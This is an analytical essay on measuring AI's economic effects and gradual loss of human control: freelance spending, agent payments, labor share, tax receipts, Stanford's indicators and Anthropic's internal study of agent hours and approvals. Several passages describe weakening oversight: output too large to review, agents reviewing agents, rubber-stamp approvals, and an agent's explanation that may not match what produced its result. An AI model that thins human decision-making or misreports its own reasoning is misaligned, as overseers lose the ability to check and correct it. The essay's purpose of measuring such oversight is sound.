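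A firm may also leave the marketplace but keep the freelancer and pay them directly. The three-cent figure leaves out the hours that employees spend doing the work with AI, and Stevens notes that he can't observe all the other costs of bringing the work in-house. If some of the drop in freelance spending had nothing to do with AI, replacing a dollar of freelance work with AI costs more than three cents.

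At least some replacement seems likely, because job offers on freelance platforms fell most for work that ChatGPT could do. Stevens does not claim that total employment has fallen, and a larger Ramp study, *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026), found that employment grew 10% at firms that adopted AI, with entry-level hiring up as well. It linked Ramp payments to Revelio's career profiles for more than 21,000 US firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger, using the same kind of profiles, had found that junior employment fell at adopters. They defined adopters as firms that advertised for AI specialists, while Kharazian's were Ramp customers that paid for AI, many of them young and growing. Growing firms tend to buy more of everything, so the AI may not have caused the hiring. Both Ramp studies could also be right, because a firm can drop its freelancers while adding employees.

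This method may be useful in practice as a monthly comparison. Ramp already publishes the shares of business spending that go to AI and to outside staff and contractors. If the share going to outside staff and contractors kept falling only in industries where the AI share was rising, contractors would probably be losing work.

### Purchases by agents

So far the buyer has been a person or a firm's finance department, but an AI agent can also choose a product and pay for it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that agents are starting to trade with one another at a scale and speed that people can't directly oversee. They expect this trade to grow, unplanned, into a large market with few barriers separating it from the human economy.

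Payment companies have begun to mark agents' purchases, mainly to prevent fraud. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, replaces the card number with a code issued to a particular agent, so the bank can distinguish the agent's purchases from its owner's. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent signs its requests to a shop's website so the shop can tell it from a malicious bot. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the most relevant here, attaches a signed record of what the person authorized and a flag for whether the person was present when the agent paid. In principle, a bank could add up the payments agents made each day without the person present.

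Neither the card networks nor the AI companies seem to publish regular totals for payments by AI agents, so outsiders can't tell how large the volume is. Any total would also be incomplete, because an agent that logs in to a shop and uses its owner's saved card leaves the same record as the owner would. Rike and Buchanan (2026) reported in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that OpenAI announced a wallet for agents' purchases in November 2026. A week earlier, they had reported that United Airlines, eBay and others were moving to block AI agents. If shops turn away agents that identify themselves, customers have a reason to use unidentified ones.

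Ramp has tried an indirect test of how independently agents work. Agents can run every day, so if they worked without people, AI use should be spread fairly evenly over the week, with about 14% on each day. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian and Stevens (2026) found that Sunday's share of businesses' token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. They conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

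This is good evidence against the idea that most business AI already runs around the clock, but much weaker evidence that people are supervising it. Insurers receive most claims on weekdays, so a system that settled claims without human involvement would also be less active on Sundays. The decline in Sunday's share may also partly reflect new users. If programmers who worked weekends were among the first customers and ordinary offices joined later, Sunday's share would fall even if the programmers' agents had become more independent.

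### What happened when agents traded for people

Anthropic has run two small markets in which AI agents traded on behalf of its employees. In *Project Deal*, agents listed people's belongings, negotiated and closed deals in the company's chat system, with no human intervention once trading began. The sequel, *Project Swap* (Anthropic, 2026), was more controlled. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. An agent then traded on their behalf. Each person also ranked ten books, so the researchers could check how accurately the agent had inferred their preferences.

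The agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent ordered about 27 correctly, where guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be, but an agent with this accuracy could easily get its owner the wrong book. The agents bargained well, and their main problem was knowing too little about the people they represented.

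The researchers then reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. If that also holds in real markets, someone who can afford only a weaker model may get worse deals even if they give it careful instructions. However, a swap of free books among employees of one AI company differs greatly from a market for insurance or labor, where the other side may be trying to exploit the agent.

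The experiment also bears on consumers' power over companies, because choosing what to buy is one way people keep companies in line, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If a household lets an agent choose, it still spends the same money, so consumer spending statistics would not change. But companies would then have a reason to please the agent, which may know its owner's preferences only slightly better than chance. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) identifies a related gap in the technical standards for agent commerce, which lack a layer for deciding who gets scarce goods when agents compete for them.

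### Spending that no person approves

A more direct measure of lost control would be the share of a firm's spending that no person approved. Suppose an insurer spends $1 million in a month. Managers approve $600,000 of it bill by bill, and $250,000 goes on rent and other contracts that a person signed earlier. AI agents spend the other $150,000 on repairs and data, choosing the suppliers within a monthly limit. The share would be 15%. Including the $250,000 would be misleading, because firms had standing orders and automatic restocking long before they had AI agents. If the share rose to 40%, people would be deciding less of the firm's spending, even if the number of employees stayed the same.

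Some business spending on AI already lacks a clear owner. Bacudo (2026), in *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams*, reports that firms often record AI use under an API key, the code a program uses to identify itself to an AI company, instead of under a particular manager's budget. An agent that keeps retrying a failed task overnight can therefore run up a bill that nobody chose to incur. Ramp sells a product to solve this problem, developed with more than 1,300 businesses, so it has a reason to stress how common the problem is. But the product also sorts spending by user and key, so it could help show how much AI use comes from automated systems.

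The hardest part is deciding what counts as approval. A manager who sets a $150,000 limit has approved the total, but may never have heard of the suppliers. A manager who clicks "approve" on 400 invoices in an afternoon is recorded as having approved each one, even without reading them. Auditors could ask the named approvers of a random sample of payments what each payment was for and what the alternatives were. That would take weeks, so the payment data would be less timely.

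## Tax receipts and labor's share of income

In the United States, employers withhold income tax and payroll tax from each paycheck, add their own half of the payroll tax, and send the money to the Treasury. The amount depends on the wages they have just paid. Employers with large payrolls must send it by the next business day, and small ones by the middle of the following month. Every business day, the Treasury publishes what it received the day before. No other official figure on pay appears so quickly, and this one has no sampling error because it is a count of money received.

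The UK publishes its payroll-tax data monthly but in much more detail. Employers report each employee's pay to HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, on or before payday. Statisticians use these reports to estimate the number of employees and their median pay, and publish a first estimate around the middle of the following month. They give separate figures for age groups, industries and regions, but not for occupations, which employers don't have to report. The first estimate can be badly wrong because some reports arrive late. For May 2025 it showed a fall of 109,000 employees, which was revised a month later to a fall of 25,000.

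### How many lost jobs would show in US receipts

US withheld taxes total roughly $3.5 trillion a year, so a 1% fall would be $35 billion. At 2026 tax rates, a single worker who earns $45,000 accounts for about $10,100 of the total, with $6,900 in payroll tax (including the employer's half) and $3,200 in income tax. About 3.5 million such jobs would have to disappear to lower receipts by 1%. If the lost jobs paid $80,000, as many junior software jobs do, the number would be about 1.7 million.

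If the age and occupation shares in the ADP sample applied to the whole country, workers aged 22 to 25 would hold about 6.7 million jobs in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. About half of those jobs would have to disappear before withheld receipts fell by 1%. The 11% fall in such jobs in the ADP records would reduce receipts by only about 0.2%, or less if growth in other jobs offset part of the loss.

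Ordinary pay growth could hide even a 1% loss of tax receipts. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), hourly pay and benefits in the second quarter were 3.7% higher than a year earlier. If jobs and hours had stayed the same, receipts would have grown by roughly 3.7%. If 1% of receipts had been lost, they would have grown by about 2.7%, and an analyst with only the Treasury's figures could not tell this apart from a year of smaller pay rises.

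Employers also withhold tax from bonuses. A single $1 million bonus produces about $258,000 in withheld tax, as much as 25 of the $45,000 jobs. When an employee receives shares as part of their pay, the employer withholds tax on the value of the shares that day. An AI boom that raised technology companies' share prices could therefore increase receipts in the same month those companies stopped hiring graduates. A stock market crash would reduce receipts and could cause a false alarm without anyone losing a job.

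Changes in tax rules have similar effects. In 2020 Congress let employers postpone their half of Social Security tax, so receipts fell by more than pay did. Receipts also vary with the calendar, because a month with five Fridays has more paydays than a month with four. Withheld taxes exclude freelancers, who pay their own tax, mostly in quarterly installments. If a firm replaced its freelancers with AI, as some of Ramp's customers may have done, its withheld taxes would not change.

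The British count of employees avoids most of these problems, because a bonus or a tax cut doesn't change the number of people on a payroll. But a fall in the count doesn't show why it fell. For example, British employers began paying a higher rate of payroll tax in April 2025, which made workers more expensive just as AI agents were spreading. Daily US receipts are useful for detecting a sudden, general fall in pay, as in a recession, but the British count is more useful for detecting a slow loss of junior jobs because it is broken down by age.

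### How the labor share works

FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* (2026) defines the labor share in the usual way, as a sector's total pay and benefits divided by its output in current dollars. The rest of the output goes mainly to owners and lenders, or toward replacing worn-out equipment. Inflation that raises pay and output equally leaves the ratio unchanged, so it can't hide a fall in workers' share.

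Suppose workers receive $55 of an economy's $100 income. The next year, after inflation, their pay grows 3% and total income grows 5%. Workers now receive $56.65 out of $105, so their share has fallen from 55% to about 54% even though they have more money. After ten years at these rates, workers would be much better off, with 34% more pay, but their share would be about 45%. Relative disempowerment might look like this in the national accounts, if income were a fair measure of influence.

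The investment firm PIMCO argues that labor's share of income is a better guide to the effects of technology than unemployment. US output per hour has risen nearly fourfold since 1960 without persistent mass unemployment, but displaced workers may have to take lower-paid jobs, and owners may keep more of the gains. The unemployment rate would not show either change.

### The record lows of 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a labor share every quarter for the nonfarm business sector. It appears about five weeks after the quarter ends, which is slow compared with tax receipts, and the bureau later revises it. Recent figures, as first published or revised, were:

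| Quarter | Labor share | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 53.8% | as reported at the time |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% | as reported at the time |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.9% | first, in August |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% | revised, in September |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% | first, in November |

All five were record lows when they appeared, in a series that began in 1947. The last one can be a record only if the bureau has since raised its second-quarter estimate from 52.8%. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the share "declined" to 53.0%, which also implies an upward revision. A week after that release, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr was still quoting 52.8% as the record, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The revision and the movement it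 corrects are both small. An alert set for any reading below 53% would have gone off in August, but by November the figures would no longer have supported it.

The other record is in a broader measure, the share of gross domestic income that goes to employees' pay and benefits. Gross domestic income is everything earned from production in the country, including wages and profits. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' share was 49.6% in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half.

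The two figures differ because the business measure leaves out government, nonprofit institutions, farms and owner-occupied housing, all of which gross domestic income includes. Gross domestic income also counts the rent that homeowners would otherwise have to pay. Almost none of that income is wages, so it lowers the labor share. Including government raises the share, because much of government's measured output is its employees' pay.

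The measures also treat the self-employed differently. The bureau's business measure counts part of their earnings as pay for labor, while the broader measure, at 49.6%, includes only employees. If a claims clerk earning $50,000 left an insurer to do the same work freelance for the same money, the broader measure would lose $50,000 of pay and the business measure would barely change. A move toward freelance work could therefore look like a loss of labor income in the broader measure. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) describes the 52.8% as a share of gross domestic product, a common mistake that makes the two figures seem to contradict each other.

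### Whether AI caused the fall

Inflation explains much of the sharp drop in the second quarter. The labor share equals labor cost per unit of output divided by the price per unit. In the September estimates, labor cost per unit rose at an annual rate of 1.2%, while the share fell from 53.7% to 52.8%, an annual rate of about 6.5%. The prices businesses received must therefore have risen at an annual rate of around 8%. Output per hour, which should rise if AI lets firms produce more with fewer people, grew at an annual rate of only 1.4%. Later revisions make the drop smaller but don't point to a different cause. *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes the inflation of the spring and summer to oil. If oil prices fell back, the labor share might recover part of its loss.

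Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the gap between pay and profits largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg's account attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, restraint in hiring after the pandemic, and capital spending. Official figures fit this view. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour had grown 2.1% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947. A Federal Reserve (2026) staff note from July also found limited signs of a broad transformation in output and labor market data. Daco still does not regard 50% as a floor for labor's share, and thinks it could keep falling if the gains continue to go to owners and a small number of firms.

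Most of the long decline happened before modern AI existed. The business measure peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). At least nine of the thirteen points lost since the peak were therefore lost years before ChatGPT. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis found that the US labor share in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, was already the lowest since the Great Depression. Karabarbounis examines possible causes including technology, globalization, higher markups (the gap between a firm's prices and its costs) and the concentration of business in fewer firms. GDN Online adds weakening labor unions.

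Experts disagree on when the decline in labor's share began. PIMCO describes the share as broadly stable until around 1980, while Barr dates the fall from 2001. Since they differ by about twenty years even with the full data series, a turning point caused by AI would be hard to recognize within a few quarters.

AI could also reduce the labor share without replacing any workers, because large AI profits at chipmakers and cloud companies can make income from capital grow faster than pay. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 17.8%, while their hourly pay and benefits rose 3.5%. Some of that profit probably came from AI, but these figures don't show how much. PIMCO expects the pressure on the labor share to increase, partly because the largest AI companies can learn from usage records which of their customers' tasks are ready for automation.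 Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, considers a better outcome possible, in which AI makes workers more productive and those on lower and middle incomes benefit most.

A better test would compare industries, as the payroll studies compare occupations. If the labor share fell in industries that had spent heavily on AI and held steady in otherwise similar ones, AI would be a more plausible cause. The effects of AI can't be separated from those of oil prices in the national figure, so its record lows are weak evidence that AI has displaced workers.

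### Stanford's twelve indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes the payroll dashboard, also tracks capital's share of income, roughly the share that doesn't go to labor. This is one of 12 indicators on the lab's Transformation Tracker, which launched in June 2026 as the Takeoff Tracker. The lab uses the tracker to look for an economic transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster.

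The idea comes from a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who asked whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", a point after which improvements in computing and AI would make growth rise rapidly. Nordhaus proposed six tests and concluded that the singularity was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains which of them the lab kept. Three are in the tracker:

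- faster productivity growth
- a rising capital share
- a rising share of computers and software in the capital stock

The lab left out how easily capital can replace labor because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain. It plans to add productivity growth that standard accounts miss once it can measure this regularly. The remaining test, a rising ratio of capital to output, could mislead. The ratio might rise because firms build data centers long before these add much to output, and it might fall in a fully automated economy because each unit of capital produces more and more.

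The lab then added measures such as energy use and interest rates. Interest rates belong on the list because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. The results as of July 1, 2026 were:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | capital share; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
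| Neutral | output growth; labor productivity growth; total factor productivity growth; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; primary energy use |

Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that additional labor and capital don't explain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found "no decisive evidence of transformation" overall. Its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion with data to May, when seven indicators were neutral, three mild and two strong.

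The capital share's "strong" rating mostly reflects the long decline in the labor share that began before modern AI. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, typically from 1997. It then simulates many paths the series could have taken since, as if the trend had stopped in 2010. A recent average at or above the 95th percentile of these paths counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild. A series can therefore receive a strong rating by continuing an old upward trend, without speeding up. The lab chose this rule because it regards a persistent trend as evidence, and it describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical rise.

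Some mild ratings will also occur by chance. If nothing had changed since 2010, each indicator would still have about a 20% chance of a mild or strong rating, so two or three of the 12 would get one. Six actually did, but several of those measure overlapping kinds of computing investment and shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

Investment in computers can boom while output growth stays normal, partly because the United States imports so many of them. Roytburg reports that net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, compared with about $50 billion a year through 2023. Gross domestic product includes each imported machine as investment and subtracts it as an import, so the purchase adds nothing to the total.

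The most interesting indicator of human disempowerment may be the capital share along the electronics supply chain. Part of a computer's price goes to workers at each stage of production, from mining to chipmaking to assembly, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of capital. At 100%, machines could in principle produce more machines without paid human work. The share has been flat or slightly falling, so electronics production still seems to depend on people about as much as before.

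The tracker is better at confirming a transformation than at warning of one. The lab is looking for explosive growth, and it chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators. People could gradually lose influence in an economy that grew 2% a year while most of the 12 indicators stayed neutral.

### From income to power

Whether people lose influence when labor's share of income falls depends partly on who owns the companies. Two countries could both have a labor share of 30%. In the first, all citizens have an equal stake in a fund that owns the companies, and they receive dividends and vote on who runs them. In the second, 1% of the population owns everything. Most people in the first country have far more economic power. The United States is closer to the second, since the richest tenth of households own the great majority of company shares, so a falling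 labor share there moves income toward a minority.

A high labor share does not guarantee that workers have political influence. When the US share peaked in late 1960, officials in Mississippi were keeping nearly all Black citizens from voting. The measure also counts a chief executive's salary the same way as a cleaner's, so it can stay steady while most workers' share of income falls.

Phillips nevertheless links the latest record low to a marked worsening of labor's bargaining position over the past five years. The link is plausible, because a firm that can raise output without hiring has less reason to offer higher pay. But people who lose bargaining power at work can still vote. PIMCO expects that a lower labor share could push voters toward populist policies and lead governments to intervene more. People would then recover some of their economic losses through politics, whereas Kulveit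 and colleagues fear that losses of economic and political influence will reinforce each other.

Governments can also replace lost wages with benefits, and retired people show that a group can live largely on such payments and remain powerful. A common objection is that this income is less secure than wages, because people who depend on it have little to withhold except their votes. Voters can still lose these payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-wealth fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year.

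But the Alaskan payments did continue, and wages are not especially secure either. An American employer can usually dismiss a worker at short notice. The reply compares a state benefit with the wage of someone whose work is in demand, but a government would be replacing wages because AI had reduced that demand. A clerk whose job AI can do more cheaply gains little protection from being able to strike, and a benefit that millions of voters defend might well be safer for that clerk than the job. Owning shares could be safer than both, since taking away property is usually harder than cutting a yearly payment. However, it would help only people who acquired the shares before their wages fell.

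Tax data offer a more direct measure of how much the state depends on workers. Taxes withheld from pay supply roughly two-thirds of US federal revenue. If that share fell to one-third because taxes on AI companies' profits made up the difference, the government would be more like the oil states that Kulveit and colleagues compare to an automated economy. Roytburg raises a milder concern, that the tax base and political constituency of a boom may grow much more slowly than the economy. Anyone can calculate the share from the Treasury's monthly accounts, but it also changes with tax law, including any new taxes a government adopts because wages are shrinking. Higher tariffs, for example, would lower it even if every worker kept the same job and pay.

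## How much people still decide inside firms that run on AI agents

Data on jobs and income can't show whether people still make the decisions. Suppose a bank's credit officer reads and decides 30 loan applications a day. The bank then introduces an AI agent that reads the applications and recommends decisions, and the officer now approves 300 recommendations a day. The officer is still employed and a person's name is still on every decision, but an eight-hour day now allows 96 seconds per application instead of 16 minutes, so the officer can't be examining most of them properly.

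A milder change has already happened at Anthropic, where a product design team used to write short pieces of website text, such as the greetings on Claude's home page. In the spring of 2026 the team began using AI to write them, and its members moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). Anthropic's interviews with 58 client companies suggest that such changes are common, because the companies often got the most value from AI by reorganizing roles around it. The design team's members may even have gained influence, since they now write instructions that Claude follows. Finding out whether people are losing control therefore requires measuring decisions directly.

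### The measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues expect human oversight to become a formality in many places. AI systems may work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to follow, and a firm that insists on strict oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. In government, politicians could still pass the laws while relying on AI to tell them what to pass, how to write it and what the existing law is. The paper lists measures that might detect this, but few people collect anything close to them:

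| Proposed measure | Closest existing data |
|---|---|
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | no regular figures |
| AI spending that nobody supervises | some payment systems can mark agents' purchases, but no regular totals |
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labor and capital | none; the national accounts have no such category |
| Share of widely consumed content made mainly by people | occasional estimates from AI-text detectors, which make mistakes |
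| How common and how deep relationships between people and AI are | surveys and AI companies' occasional studies of conversations |
| Complexity of legislation | the laws themselves, which are public |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces | partial government lists of AI systems in use |

Legislation is the easiest to measure, but laws were getting longer and more complex well before AI could draft them. US federal agencies and British departments publish lists describing AI systems they use, but each system is one entry, so a tool that decides a million benefit claims a year counts the same as one that answers staff questions about annual leave.

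The public dashboards from Stanford, Ramp and Anthropic track employment, spending and AI use, but not who makes decisions inside firms. The closest measure is the autonomy score in Anthropic's usage index, but it describes a single conversation and doesn't show what authority the user's employer has given the AI.

The share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI is the most relevant measure here and the hardest to define. If an agent finds three suppliers, recommends one and drafts the contract, and a manager signs it, people could reasonably disagree about who made the decision.

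### What Anthropic measured among its own staff

The most detailed public figures for any one firm come from an October 2026 study of Anthropic's workforce by Wilmers and colleagues, which also supplied the hiring and hours figures mentioned earlier. They present the company as a possible leading indicator for the rest of the economy because it has organized its work so thoroughly around AI. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, lists the study's sources as personnel records, logs of agents' activity, calendars, Slack messages, interviewers' scorecards for job candidates and interviews with 17 employees, and points out that any company could copy the method.

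The definitions matter as much as the results. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, sets most of them out:

| Measure | Result | How the study calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hours per employee hour | 6 in August 2026 (19 in the research organization) | running time of sessions that employees direct, including subagents but not waits over 30 minutes, divided by headcount × 40 hours a week |
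| Session time spent waiting for a person | about 80% | share of the elapsed time in interactive sessions |
| Time needed to read a week of agent output | 12 to 424 hours, depending on department | output tokens × 0.75 words, read at 250 words a minute |
| Sessions spent managing agents | up from 10% to 22% | an automatic classifier sorts a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries |
| Junior share of technical hires | down from 27% to 9% | employment records |

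A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a job. If an employee's agent splits a task among five subagents that each run for an hour, they add five agent hours to the total. At six agent hours per employee hour, the average employee directs 240 agent hours in a 40-hour week, equivalent to six agents running the whole time.

The date when agents began working more hours than people depends on which agents are counted. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it in March 2026, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article, puts it in May. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the March figure includes agents that run entirely on their own, which the six-to-one ratio leaves out. Counted separately, the agents that employees direct may have overtaken people in May. An alert set for the crossover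 could therefore have gone off in either March or May, depending on a definition that few readers would check.

### More output than anyone can read

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports that reading a week of agent output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours, and an engineer who spent 40 of them reading would get through about 9% of the engineering and research output.

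This doesn't mean that 91% of the work is out of control. Much of an agent's output is probably intermediate steps that nobody needs to read, and a manager with ten human staff doesn't read everything they write either. Engineers can also test code without reading every line. But the figures do show that people can personally check only a limited share of the work, and a very small share in engineering.

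Employees have responded by automating part of the supervision. Hochstein describes one agent that sorts requests from other agents, and a setup in which one agent reviews another's output. Kulveit and colleagues predicted something similar for governments, where review of AI decisions might depend on more AI. This can work well if the reviewing agent makes different mistakes from the one it reviews, but two versions of the same model may miss the same errors.

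The agents also make it hard for an employee who can read only a tenth of their output to tell which tenth matters. One engineer complained that they request trivial help as urgently as help in an emergency, and compared them to children who sound equally urgent whether they want a juice box opened or have a bleeding finger.

The study calls the work of planning for agents, monitoring them and documenting how to use them "meta-work". Its share of employees' interactive sessions with Claude more than doubled. The share was 22% overall and highest in infrastructure teams, at 29%. Bot Mutiny wrongly gives the 22% as a share of employees' time, but the study doesn't record how long people spend on work outside these sessions.

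Calendar data provide some evidence that people still make the larger decisions. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, and technical staff who manage nobody spend 16% more. The study's explanation, as Hochstein reports it, is that engineers now do more strategic work and have to talk it through with each other. Rapid growth also produces meetings, so the calendar data are only suggestive. Agent logs may not record the decisions people make in these meetings, which limits their use as a source.

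### Fewer juniors as a share, but probably more in number

Juniors' share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In the non-technical departments, according to Park, juniors' share of both hires and staff has changed little and is about a quarter.

Meanwhile the company tripled in size in a year. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, adds that technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce. If these changes all happened over the same period, a company of 100 people with 61 technical staff, about 13 of them junior, would have grown to 300 people with 168 technical staff, about 24 of them junior. The periods don't match exactly, but the number of junior technical staff has almost certainly risen.

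Some managers connect the falling share with AI. When Anthropic surveyed them in April 2026, about one in three of those who run machine-learning teams reported cutting back on hiring because of AI, as did about one in five in software engineering. In 20% of the answers about how AI had changed their daily work, respondents described moving from doing the work to managing Claude. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment, and less on expertise in a particular technical field, which suggests Anthropic still wants people to make decisions. This shift could become a problem if checking an agent's work requires the expertise that managers now value less.

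### What outside researchers and the authors say against it

Researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the study's purpose more than its figures. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said it reads like the work of "a company that wants to sell shares" and noted that no outside auditor had assessed it. The Guardian reported that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it shortsighted to give development work to AI while hiring fewer beginners, and found it strange to describe human attention as a bottleneck.

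Research by Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University found that job markets exposed to AI were deteriorating before ChatGPT's release, as the payroll data also suggest. This is a good reason to doubt that AI explains the whole national trend, but it has little bearing on what happened inside Anthropic in 2026.

Posada's criticism is fair, and outsiders can't settle it because Anthropic released only totals and charts. Anthropic is about to sell shares, so it has a reason to want investors to believe that agents multiply its output. It has less obvious reason to publish that its engineers could never read what those agents write. So the reading times are probably more trustworthy than the productivity claims, although both come from the same unpublished logs.

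Code commits (saved changes to a program) per engineer reached about five times their December 2025 level, but Wilmers and colleagues caution that more code isn't necessarily better or more valuable to the business. They also compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who had not, allowing for each person's usual output and for changes common to everyone in a given month, and found that output rose after adoption. They acknowledge, however, that adoption wasn't random and that an engineer may start using agents because a large coding project is about to begin.

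The study found no difference between agents' code and people's code in how often someone later deleted or reversed it. This is reassuring if engineers check both equally closely, but if they rarely reread agents' code, some faulty code would stay in place and be counted as successful.

Anthropic has also set up an internal early warning system to track jobs at risk of disruption, and the company tries to move people before their work disappears. But according to the paper, none of the company's measures helps the juniors it no longer hires.

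### Why six hours to one is not six decisions to one

Suppose an agent spends 60 hours testing a program, and an engineer then takes ten minutes to decide whether to release it. The ratio of agent time to human time is 360 to 1, but the engineer makes the decision that matters to customers. Another agent might reset the prices of 5,000 products in two minutes, which would add almost nothing to the count of agent hours even though no person chose any of those prices.

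Like token counts, agent hours can fall while agents take on more work, if a new model works faster. A rising ratio shows that a firm is using more agent labor of some kind, but not how much authority the firm gave the agents to do it.

Waiting time is even harder to interpret. When an agent stops for 20 minutes until a person answers, the log records the same wait whether the person was reading its plan carefully and finding a mistake or was at lunch and then clicked "approve" without looking.

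The waiting share also rises when agents get faster. If an agent works for 20 minutes and then waits 20 for an answer, it spends 50% of the session waiting. If a better model finishes the work in five minutes and the person still takes 20 to answer, the share is 80%, although the person's behavior hasn't changed. Running several agents at once has a similar effect. One Anthropic employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", and because a person can attend properly to only one agent at a time, some of the waiting is time the other agents spend in a queue.

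If waits under 30 minutes count toward agent hours, as the definition seems to allow, the six-to-one ratio may also include some of this idle time. The study treats human attention as the limit on what agents can produce, but Hochstein notes that it never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A company trying to reduce waiting could let agents ask people less often, which would improve its efficiency figures but leave fewer decisions to people.

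### How often users approve and interrupt

Approvals and interruptions measure control more closely than hours do. Claude Code users can approve each action, such as a file edit or a command, or let the agent act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let it run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and the most experienced in more than 40%.

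This doesn't necessarily mean that people give up control as they get comfortable, because experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between one human message and the next.) They seem to have stopped checking every step in advance and started watching for trouble instead, as an experienced supervisor might with a competent employee. That can be better oversight than routinely clicking "yes" at every step, provided the person is watching. The interruption rate can't confirm that users are watching, because it would also rise if the agent made more mistakes.

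On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Some of the remaining human control therefore depends on the agent's judgment of when to ask. According to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so these habits affect a large part of their work.

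Anthropic asked its staff about delegation more directly in an August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers (Anthropic, 2025, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*). More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to Claude. The answers depend on what each person means by "fully", but repeating the question every quarter would give a firm a fairly informative trend at little expense.

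Delegation inside firms differs from people handing over their own judgment in conversation, which Anthropic also studies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs of this, such as a user asking what to say to a partner and sending the reply word for word. It found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Those users give up control over their own lives and can take it back by closing the chat. When a bank delegates its lending to an AI agent, the applicants bear the consequences and have no say in whether an agent handles their case.

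### What a record of one decision could look like

A usable measure would record who may start a decision, who may approve it, who may reverse it and who understands it. Suppose the bank refuses a nurse's application for a $250,000 home loan:

| Question | What the bank records | The nurse's application |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start it? | who or what opened the case, and who set the rules | the nurse applied, and an agent began the review under risk limits that an executive had set |
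| Who may approve it? | the approver, the alternatives open to them, the time spent and the documents opened | the credit officer spent 70 seconds and opened one of nine documents; granting the loan would have required a written justification |
| Who may reverse it? | who, until when and at what cost | the officer or a supervisor, within 30 days, but only if the nurse appeals |
| Who understands it? | whether the approver can give the main reason and say what would change the result | the officer blamed existing debts, but the agent had ignored the nurse's overtime pay |

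An ordinary approval log would contain only the officer's name and the word "approved". The fuller record shows that the officer had the authority to disagree but little time to do it, and that disagreeing took more work than agreeing. An auditor can check the last row by running the application again with the overtime included and seeing whether the recommendation changes. The auditor shouldn't rely on the agent's own explanation, which may not match what produced the result.

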